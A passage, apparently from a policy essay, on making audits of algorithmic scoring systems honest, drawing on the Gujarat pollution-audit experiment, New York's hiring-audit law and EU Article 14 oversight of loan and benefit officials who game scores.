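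An auditor may also keep quiet about what she finds, especially if the organisation she checks is paying her. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

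Under New York's hiring law, employers commission their own audits. A regulator could instead follow the Gujarat design by collecting a fee from every company that uses a high-risk score and assigning the auditors itself. Nobody has shown that this works as well for software as for pollution. Rechecking the auditors would cost more, because an assessment of a complicated model is harder to repeat than a pollution reading.

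Rules that divide access by audience are harder to apply to frontline officials. Article 14 relies on staff who can understand a system's output and override it, but it does not distinguish staff who only review a case from those who also enter its data. Some of the European bank's loan officers and Colombia's municipal staff used what they knew about the score to get cases past the cut-off.

Withholding the score until staff have submitted the data seems compatible with Article 14, because an official could still question or override the result. Requiring a second employee to check later changes would slow down honest corrections. If an official noticed that she had typed 1,900 euros instead of 2,900, she and the applicant would have to wait for a colleague to check the payslip.
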